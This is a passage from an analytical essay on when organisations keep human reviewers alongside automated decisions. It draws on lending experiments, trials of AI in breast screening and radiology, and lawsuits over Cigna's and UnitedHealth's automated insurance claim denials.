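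An employer's instructions on how to use AI can also affect reviewers' decisions. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations.

### Giving suppliers more discretion

Businesses that let customers pay later are also lenders. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta 2019; journal version 2020) reports an experiment with 428 such businesses, which used a credit-scoring company's model to decide how much credit to offer. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half could use a slider to raise or lower the model's recommended limit. The others saw only the recommendation, although some could still depart from it in other ways.

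The lenders with the slider moved further from the model and got customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores. But the improvement came entirely from private companies with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The lenders made no measurable improvement for private companies that did use social media. Public data already gave the model enough information about these companies, even though they were the kind of small businesses that supposedly need a lender who knows them.

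Discretion made credit risk worse where several lenders competed for the same customer. These lenders also gained more future orders, so they may have accepted the risk deliberately. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time, but a supplier also wants to sell more goods. A reviewer can therefore score worse on the model's measure and still serve the firm's wider interests.

Costello and colleagues followed the lenders for only three months after introducing the slider, and suppliers often know their customers better than banks do. But the researchers assigned the slider at random, so their result gives stronger evidence than the Chinese study does that people can improve on a machine's recommendations.

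### Why some car lenders keep underwriters

Car lenders that compete for similar customers differ widely in how much they automate lending decisions. Hyundai Capital and Mercedes-Benz Financial automate almost everything, Toyota and Honda use both people and programs, and Fifth Third Bank has people underwrite every loan in Khoei's data. At lenders that use both, a program decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a credit analyst. The analyst doesn't see everything behind the program's recommendation and judges the application independently, which should reduce automation bias. Analysts sometimes investigate too, for example by calling the dealer about an income that seems too high for the applicant's job.

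Khoei argues that lenders keep analysts partly because they expect people to handle sudden economic changes better than automated systems do. To test this, Khoei used credit-score cutoffs at Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies. Borrowers just above a cutoff were more likely to get an automated decision than similar borrowers just below it, and Khoei compared the two groups before and after the pandemic began.

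Automated loans were an estimated 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year than human-approved ones, and 14.3 points more likely within three years. The three-year estimate warrants caution because only 2.7% of loans near the cutoffs defaulted in that time. Crossing a cutoff raised the chance that a loan was automated by only about 8.5 points, so the method scales up a small difference in defaults between borrowers on either side into a large estimate for the few whose treatment the cutoff changed. The evidence that automation raised defaults is more convincing than the estimate of how much, particularly since lenders that automated everything also did worse than lenders that used both methods.

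The human underwriters adapted by making smaller, shorter loans. They also gave less weight to credit scores that payment relief had inflated, and they anticipated layoffs in the industries the pandemic hit hardest.

Keeping underwriters therefore works somewhat like insurance. Suppose human review costs a lender $50 a loan in an ordinary year and saves $600 a loan in a crisis year. The lender breaks even if one year in 13 is a crisis. But in the other 12 years, a rival without underwriters reports higher profits, and investors may not wait for a crisis to show which lender was right. The lender also can't easily lay off its underwriters and rehire them when a crisis starts. Khoei found that lenders using both methods sent only modestly more applications to people during the pandemic, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring took time.

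### Which reasons are likely to last

Soft information is the best-supported reason for keeping human deciders, but their advantage can shrink as more of that information is recorded. When a loan officer types that a borrower's son will help with the interest, the lender has a record that a later model could use. The people who remain will increasingly need to gather new information, by meeting applicants or questioning dealers, because a reviewer who works from the same file as the machine has little to add.

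Decisions about rare events are harder to automate because there are few past cases to learn from. Large transactions also help preserve human work, because the cost of someone's time need not grow with the money at stake. Half an hour of work that costs $50 is 5% of a $1,000 loan but only 0.005% of a $1 million trade, so a broker who improves the price of a large order even slightly can be worth paying.

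Customers who pay for a person give a firm a more direct reason to keep one, but they may not be paying for that person's judgement. D-Orders now make up about 60% of the volume in NYSE's closing auction for large companies' stocks, according to *NYSE Closing Auction* (Lichoulas, 2025). Since August 2025, floor brokers have used software to automate the entry of all D-Orders. Clients still need a broker because NYSE reserves these orders for the floor, a requirement it could end by changing its rules.

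## Reading medical scans

The work of a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, resembles underwriting in that both jobs consist largely of looking at a file and judging how likely a tumour or a default is. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) opens by quoting this remark and reports an experiment in which a machine did outperform most radiologists. Yet ten years after Hinton's forecast, many hospitals are short of radiologists, and a person still reads almost every scan.

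### Who reads a scan and who pays

A radiographer takes the images and a radiologist interprets them on a screen, often in another building or another country. The radiologist usually also has notes from the doctor who ordered the scan, and writes a report that this doctor uses to decide on treatment. In the US, insurers typically pay one fee for taking the scan and another for interpreting it. Many US hospitals buy readings from teleradiology companies, whose radiologists work remotely. Agarwal and colleagues paid such companies $7.50 to $13 per chest X-ray reading, and the radiologists spent just under three minutes on each patient.

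In Europe, public breast screening programmes regularly invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In most countries two radiologists read each one, a system called double reading. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, if the two disagree, or both see something suspicious, a further discussion or an arbitrator usually settles whether to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading makes screening more accurate, but it takes twice the labour, and about 97% of the images are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells software for reading them.

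Vejborg, who heads the Copenhagen region's screening programme, reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) that each reading there takes three minutes or less. Recalling a woman takes far longer, because she may need a physical examination, an ultrasound and a needle biopsy. Vejborg counts one recall as equal to 30 to 50 readings.

False alarms can therefore cancel much of the time automation saves. Vejborg's group simulated what would have happened if an early version of their AI software had read 114,421 past mammograms alone. When they set it to catch as many cancers as the radiologists had, it raised 5,825 false alarms instead of 2,107. By Vejborg's rule of thumb, the extra recalls would have used up between half and four-fifths of the time saved by not having radiologists read the scans. The programme itself would have had to handle this extra work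 within weeks.

### Why missed cancers take years to count

Missed cancers are much harder to count than false alarms. The usual measure is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. One may appear two years after the mammogram, and the woman may go to a different hospital about the lump. Some of these tumours were too small to see at the time of the mammogram or had not yet formed. Two readers, and sometimes an arbitrator, agreed on the result, so it is hard to blame any one of them.

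Proving that a woman did not have cancer takes even longer. The Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* classified a suspicious-looking mammogram as harmless only after two more normal screening rounds, which required up to six years of follow-up.

The length of follow-up also affects how accurate readers appear. An evaluation of Google's AI in the British health service, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for 39 months and found that the first human reader had caught 44% of the cancers and the AI 54%. In a Swedish trial with two years of follow-up, ordinary double reading caught 74%. Some of the difference comes from counting one reader instead of two, but a longer follow-up also adds cancers that nobody could have seen on the original image. Lenders don't have this problem,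 because everyone agrees on whether a borrower paid.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from that Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

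The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings and had 29% more cancers detected at screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This reduction implies that nearly nine in ten of these women had one reader instead of two. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

In the trial's final results, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers (cancers that screening missed) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12% fewer. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was at most 20% worse, and it narrowly passed. The share of healthy women who correctly got a normal result was 98.5% in both groups.

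The 29% increase in detected cancers is less impressive than it sounds. Lund University counted 82 interval cancers, those found between screenings, with AI and 93 without. Combined with the published detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI support therefore found about 76 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 from appearing in the next two years. Radiologists would have found many of the others at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* quotes an editorial on earlier results, which warned that higher detection may not mean better outcomes for patients.

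Even this uncertain answer required more than 100,000 women and over four years. At the control group's rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would expect about nine interval cancers among those women. A radiologist who was 20% worse would expect between ten and eleven, and no manager could tell the two apart. In the car-loan experiment, by contrast, a single lender could see a clear difference in profit from its own records.

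MASAI shows that AI can replace most second readings without an obvious loss. It can't show what the remaining radiologist contributes, because the trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone.

### What radiologists do with the machine's prediction

Agarwal and colleagues did compare people with the machine. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the machine's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five specialists as the correct answer.

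The machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, while seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists did move their estimates toward the machine's predictions. This made them more accurate when the predictions ruled out a condition with high confidence and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

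Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist should combine two sources of evidence:

log(new odds) = b × log(L) + d × log(old odds)

The old odds are the radiologist's own estimate of how likely the patient is to have the condition. *L* is how many times more often the machine gives that score to patients who have the condition than to those who don't. For someone who reasons perfectly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and *L* accounts for what the radiologist has already seen. The radiologists gave the machine too little weight, so *b* was below 1. They also wrongly treated its prediction as independent of their own view, although both came from the same X-ray.

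Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The machine then raises an alert that is four times as common in patients with the disease. A radiologist who treats the alert as independent evidence arrives at 12 to 1, or 92%. But the same shadow triggered the alert. Among patients with such a shadow, the alert might be only 1.5 times as common in those with the disease, so the right answer would be 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A middling score from the machine can be even more misleading. If disease usually produces a score close to 100%, a middling score should make the radiologist *less* worried, but one who takes it at face value may become more worried.

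In the formula for the net cost of review, *h* is the extra loss when people change the machine's decisions. For most of these radiologists *h* was probably positive, since they would have come closer to the specialists' answer by copying the machine. But *h* did not have to be positive. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the machine scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of machine and radiologist would have scored 0.88. The radiologists had useful information that the machine lacked, but they lost the benefit when they combined it with the machine's answer.

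Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would usually be best to give each case either to the machine or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. This conflicts with rules on human oversight, which mostly assume that a person should look at the machine's answer and then decide. Training might teach radiologists to combine the evidence correctly, and the researchers calculate that many more cases would then go to a radiologist with AI. The study also used a program from 2019, and the radiologists saw only 50 practice examples before they started.

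Radiologists' behaviour does change with longer use of AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a US hospital system that introduced AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in the first year, but only 12% in the second. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have started checking less carefully (automation bias), and the data can't separate the two. Patient deaths hardly changed, which is reassuring, although death rates are a blunt measure of whether radiologists were right about a few disputed scans. After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all, so how much human review a patient got depended on who was working.

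### Scans that no radiologist reads

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced that it had received European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist seeing it. The certificate covers only organised screening of women without symptoms, and only images that the software classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must still read every other image.

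Certification allows a programme to use the software this way but doesn't require it to. Vara wrote that screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow", and neither of its announcements names a programme that already does. Some countries' guidelines forbid it, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The Next Web also points out that the large German study behind the certificate did not test autonomous triage. Radiologists read every image in that study, and those who chose to use the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not.

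*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify replacing radiologists entirely. The review came out too early to include the final result of the MASAI trial, but that result would not have changed the conclusion, because a person read every mammogram in the trial.

Copenhagen's records give an idea of what a programme might lose if radiologists stopped reading low-risk mammograms. There, AI is the first reader of these mammograms and one radiologist is the second, and a radiologist always makes the final decision. This cut the number of readings by a third. Between November 2021 and the end of 2022, 53,438 mammograms fell into the low-risk group. The programme recalled 215 of these women and found cancer in 14, or one cancer for about every 3,800 mammograms. At one to three minutes per mammogram,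 that is roughly 60 to 190 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer, plus about 14 false alarms.

It is hard to decide whether that is worth paying for, but a programme can do so without worrying about rivals. The answer may also change. Vejborg reports that all 14 cancers were new or had changed since each woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologist could see and the software could not. Vara's software can analyse images from up to three earlier screening rounds. But a Norwegian study of another AI system, discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), found that adding earlier images did not significantly improve the system's accuracy. The same study estimated that letting AI clear low-risk scans could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

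Vara's safeguard is a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, recalls and cancer detection, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures drift outside set limits. Such drift is a real risk, as researchers had to recalibrate Google's system when they installed it at 12 British sites. But a site can return to human reading only if it still has enough radiologists who have stayed in practice, so a programme that used the software to manage with fewer radiologists would weaken this safeguard.

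### Why the US has kept its single reader

American radiologists usually read screening mammograms alone, so replacing a reader with AI would remove the only person reviewing the scan. At the hospital described in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, the software's output is advisory and one radiologist decides whether to recall the patient.

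Even tools that write reports only produce drafts for a radiologist. In June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow Aidoc to sell the tool. Aidoc calls the drafts preliminary and says they will give radiologists more time for clinical judgement.

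The main American exception is in eye care. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, with no clinician interpreting the result. Its makers tested it in primary-care offices, where doctors would normally refer patients to an eye specialist. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. The alternative was often no examination at all, which made the system much easier to accept than one that replaces a doctor already looking at the image.

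### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Hospitals employ so many radiologists because scan volumes are rising and radiologists also do other clinical work. Liability and payment rules might explain why a radiologist reads every scan.

Healthcare in Europe reports a UK census that found a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists while demand for imaging was growing by 8%. Software would therefore have to save 29% of all radiologists' work before any of them became surplus. If demand kept growing by 8% a year, the growth would cancel even a 44% saving, as in MASAI, in less than eight years. Imaging Technology News cites research showing that US outpatients' waits for scan results more than doubled between 2014 and 2023.

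Radiologists also do much more than read scans. In Copenhagen, going by Vejborg's figures, they spend between a third and a half of their total time examining recalled women, even with AI doing some of the reading. At the US hospital system that looked for lung clots, the number of scans for clots rose by 16%, while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. If both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a given month. Those who stopped may well have moved to other work, since ten scans a month is a tiny part of the job.

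Neither explanation gives a hospital a reason to have a radiologist read a scan that a machine could read better. Fear of lawsuits might, but only if the hospital faces *extra* liability for having had no doctor look at the scan. A hospital may have to pay damages for a missed cancer whether a person or a machine missed it, so if the machine misses fewer, ordinary malpractice claims are a reason to use the machine. The extra liability belongs in *p* in the formula. At $10 a reading, a radiologist is worth keeping for this reason alone if having one avoids more than $1 million in claims per 100,000 scans. A single large award could reach that, so the fear is reasonable even if such cases are rare.

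The size of this extra liability is mostly guesswork, because hospitals have so rarely reported scans without a doctor. It could shrink if the software's maker offered to pay the claims. Liability might also preserve only the radiologist's signature and not their independent judgment, because a doctor who overrules a correct warning leaves a record for the patient's lawyer, while one who agrees with the software can cite it in their defense. Liability did not stop Sweden and Denmark from cutting second readings, but a radiologist was still responsible for each result there.

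Payment rules favour cutting human readings in Europe and keeping them in the US. A second reading costs a European screening programme money and earns it nothing, and these programmes are now cutting second readings. An American hospital that can bill only for a doctor's interpretation would lose that fee if it removed the doctor. Payment by the reading also gives American radiologists a reason to welcome software that helps them read faster and to oppose software that replaces them. But payment rules are probably the weaker protection for human review, because insurers have good reason to change them once a cheaper way to read scans is legal. They would probably start with scans that are nearly always normal, where a machine's errors are rarest.

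### Staff shortage in place of competition

A lender that kept its underwriters could lose good borrowers to rivals, but a screening programme doesn't lose patients by keeping two readers. Women come when the programme invites them, and they can't compare how many cancers different programmes miss. Keeping two readers does take up radiologists' time, though. When the programme is short of radiologists, results arrive late, and reading normal mammograms leaves them less time for biopsies.

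The shortage does push programmes toward automation. Vara cites it as the reason for its product. AJMC's *Change is Coming* quotes the announcement of MASAI's full results, in which the paper's lead author said that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks and might shorten waiting times. But a short-staffed hospital wants to keep its radiologists and have them do fewer readings. The pressure to automate also eases once the queue is gone, whereas in lending it continues, because a lender with a better model keeps taking its rivals' customers.

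Hospitals can sometimes shorten waits without removing any human review. At a San Francisco hospital, software picked out the 12.7% of screened women at highest risk so that radiologists could read their mammograms immediately. UCSF's *How New AI Cuts Breast Cancer Screening Time for High-Risk Women* (2026) reports that the wait for further tests fell from several weeks to about an hour. For women who turned out to have cancer, the average wait for a biopsy fell from more than two months to under ten days.

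Forecasts like Hinton's could also worsen a shortage of radiologists. If medical students believe them and choose other specialties, hospitals may automate because they have nobody left to hire. This would be an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", and it could happen even if the forecasts were wrong about what the machines can do.

The fact that radiologists still read scans is only weak evidence against the prediction drawn from finance. Until September 2026, no company was certified to sell breast-screening software that worked without a radiologist, so programmes could not choose to drop the last human reader. Competition like that in lending seems most likely to appear in the American teleradiology market. Hospitals there can switch suppliers, and a company that could legally report normal chest X-rays without a doctor could undercut rivals that charge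 around $10 a reading. Its customers would notice the lower price and faster reports at once, but might not learn for years whether it missed more disease.

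## Health insurers' decisions to pay or refuse

Health insurers' decisions to pay or refuse are partly medical, but their outcomes can be measured in money, as those of loans can. An insurer knows at once how much it saved by refusing to pay for a scan, while a hospital may not learn for years that a radiologist missed a cancer. If something about medicine itself protected human review, doctors should control insurers' decisions as firmly as they control the reading of scans. Reporting and lawsuits in the US suggest that doctors have less control than that at some large insurers.

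American insurers check treatment at two points. In prior authorisation, the patient's doctor has to ask the insurer to agree to pay before treatment. In claims review, the insurer checks the bill after treatment. At either point the insurer can refuse to pay because it considers the treatment medically unnecessary, but many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review the case before it does so.

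An insurer saves just as much by wrongly refusing to pay as by correctly refusing. Correct refusals hold down premiums and can spare patients useless or even harmful treatment, but a patient who is wrongly refused pays the bill, goes without treatment or spends months on an appeal.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") is a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. In a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, ProPublica reported that software flags claims that don't match the list, and that Cigna's doctors then refuse them in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said.

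Internal documents showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a claim, the same refusals would have taken 50,000 hours, which is about 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

Alan Muney, the former executive who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at it. The expense of human review had therefore protected patients even when nobody reviewed their claims, and PxDx weakened that protection as well as saving doctors' time.

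In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. According to a company presentation, Cigna would then refuse an estimated 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. The refusals would therefore have lost money if a proper review of each claim had cost even $200.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for his $350 blood test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

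Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care, because it happens after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who did not work on PxDx, found the company's explanation hard to believe, because Cigna had previously paid these claims.

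The courts have not settled who is right. In a California lawsuit, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let only some of the patients' claims proceed. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke the federal law on employee benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm". Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

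### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict is a more sophisticated tool than a list. It estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with a database of about 6 million others. A UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

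In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying while a physical therapist's notes still described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He stayed in the facility until he died a year later, and that year of care cost about $150,000.

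UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict refuses care to anyone. The company says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it, and that doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool. The coordinators use it to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether they still need to stay.

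Even on this account, the software could influence refusals. A patient whose predicted stay is short may be reviewed earlier, and a doctor might end coverage at each review. Managers' targets could add to this effect. STAT, a health news site, reported that UnitedHealth's managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the software predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If that is correct, coordinators had little freedom to disagree with the prediction, whoever signed the refusal.

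The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. The increase doesn't show how many of the extra refusals were wrong, or whether the software caused them rather than naviHealth's other methods.

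The judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The patients can still sue for breach of contract because UnitedHealth's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so a contract requires the human review at issue. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, but left open whether the tool decided coverage. The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

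The patients also argue that they overpaid for their insurance. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), their lawyers seek a "price premium", the extra amount members paid because they expected the promised review. If this argument succeeds, UnitedHealth could owe money even to members whose claims it never refused. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator.

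### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

The Minnesota complaint says that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This figure is the share of appeals that succeeded, and the complaint also says that only 0.2% of patients appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, cites a federal inquiry in which 97% of appeals against naviHealth's refusals of nursing stays succeeded. A high success rate among the few patients who appeal is weak evidence about the refusals that other patients didn't appeal.

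The best national figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health research organisation KFF. The insurers refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal. The insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22, and nobody appealed the other 885. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every upheld refusal was right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%. This is a form of the selective labels problem, because only appealed refusals get a second decision.

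People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80.7% is probably too high an estimate for all refusals. But some people with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. Even the lower limit of 9.3% is uncertain, because an insurer may reverse a refusal when the doctor sends a missing document. According to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025), the Minnesota plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth grants late-stage appeals for another reason, to keep patients from completing the appeals process, which they would normally have to do before suing.

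Appeal rates also depend on what is counted. The complaint's 0.2% is far below KFF's 11.5%, but it matches federal data on 49 million refusals in 2021 that Ali Rogin cited on PBS News Hour. Cigna expected appeals against 5% of PxDx refusals, but patients in its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, according to a congressional committee's letter reported by ProPublica. People may try harder to get an operation approved than to recover a few hundred dollars.

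Refusal rates can mislead too. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026) uses KFF's data to report that UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Elevance 4.2%. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so each refused about 13 requests per 100 members.

### How the insurer gains from a mistake

An insurer that wrongly refuses a patient makes money unless the patient appeals, whereas the lender in the car-loan experiment lost money when it approved the wrong borrower. This difference affects *s* in the formula for the net cost of review, N = c + t + s·h − p, where *s·h* is the organisation's own loss when people change the machine's decisions. When a reviewer rightly reverses a refusal, the decision is better for the patient, but the insurer loses money because it has to pay. So *s* is in effect below zero, outside its usual range of 0 to 1, which assumes that the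 organisation shares in the benefit of a better decision.

Suppose software refuses 100 claims of $350 each, and a careful review costing $50 a claim would find that 20 of the refusals are wrong. With review, the insurer pays $5,000 to its reviewers and $7,000 to patients, or $12,000. Without review, if five of the 20 patients appeal and win, and each appeal costs $300 to handle, the insurer pays $3,250. Review makes the insurer $8,750 worse off, so N is $87.50 a claim before subtracting *p*, the liability and lost acceptance that review avoids.

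Careful review is unprofitable because few patients appeal. If all 20 appealed, the insurer would pay $13,000 without review, N would be −$10, and careful review would pay for itself with the same software and reviewers.

Unlike a borrower choosing between lenders, a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a nursing facility usually can't switch plans in time, and a new plan won't pay for care already received. Medicare's yearly period for choosing a plan ends on 7 December, according to UA.News' *Страховик UnitedHealth Group оскаржив знижені рейтинги Medicare Advantage*, a Ukrainian summary of STAT's reporting. Members who leave over a refusal are likely to be ill and expensive to cover, so the insurer may not mind losing them unless Medicare pays it enough extra for their care.

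Breast-screening programmes had some freedom to keep two readers because patients couldn't easily go elsewhere. The same difficulty doesn't protect review at an insurer, which profits when wrongful refusals go uncorrected. Insurers compete for customers mostly before anyone is ill, when people can compare premiums more easily than how well each insurer decides claims. An insurer that reviews carefully and pays more claims may have to charge more than its rivals. Competition can therefore push insurers to drop genuine review, even though the software decides no better than a doctor would.

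Insurers also have reasons to avoid a reputation for wrongful refusals. Medicare rates plans from one to five stars, partly on customer satisfaction, and pays a bonus to those with at least four. Refusals are also unpopular, and 73% of people in a KFF poll called insurers' delays and denials a "major problem", according to Fierce Healthcare's *KFF*. But an insurer saves money immediately when it refuses a claim, while any loss of members or bonuses comes later and is hard to trace to that refusal.

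### Laws that require a doctor to decide

Insurers defend automation mainly by saying that it speeds up approvals while doctors still make the refusals. In June 2025, the major Medicare Advantage insurers pledged to make prior authorisation easier, with an emphasis on technology. Faster approval would help patients, since insurers could take up to 14 days to decide a standard Medicare Advantage request in 2025, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*.

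Automating only approvals is a sensible compromise. An insurer loses money when software wrongly approves a claim, so it has a strong incentive to fix the software. A legal requirement for human review is most useful for refusals, because patients are the ones harmed when a claim is wrongly refused.

Federal rules already require a physician or another qualified health professional to review any Medicare Advantage refusal on medical grounds. California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars AI from refusing, delaying or changing care on its own. Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* explains that a physician or other qualified clinician must make the final decision on medical necessity, and that the software must use the patient's own clinical information, not just general data. The law also covers insurers' contractors, according to the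 California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). Otherwise, an insurer might avoid the law by having a contractor make the refusals.

Arizona's HB 2175 responds more directly to batch signing. The text published by the Arizona Legislature requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, to use "independent medical judgment" and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) reported on 1 July that the law was in force. The association, which proposed the bill, presents it as a ban on AI making the final decision. An earlier version would have banned any use of AI to refuse claims, but the final text lets a doctor read the software's recommendation and agree with it.

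It is hard to tell whether such laws produce more than nominal review. Many states already required doctors to review refusals when Cigna's doctors were reportedly spending 1.2 seconds on each. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with its rules, but it was responding to a reporter's description and had not found a violation. Arizona's requirement to review each case should make batch signing illegal, but its provision on prior authorisation sets no minimum time, so a doctor could still open each file, glance at it and accept the recommendation.

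Insurers had to publish figures on their 2025 prior authorisations by the end of March 2026, but these figures don't show how many minutes a doctor spent on a case or how often doctors rejected the software's advice. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 12% of requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that patients appealed, while plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces refused 18% and reversed 43%. The Minnesota lawsuit may reveal more about UnitedHealth, because the court ordered the company to produce records on how it paid and evaluated the staff who recommend whether care should continue.

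Medicare is now testing a system that pays companies to find unnecessary care. DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains that the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, which began on 1 January 2026, uses AI and other tools to check selected services before treatment or before payment. It applies to traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and which has rarely required prior authorisation. The test will run for six years in six states, according to the American College of Radiology. Technology companies run the checks using both AI and clinician review.

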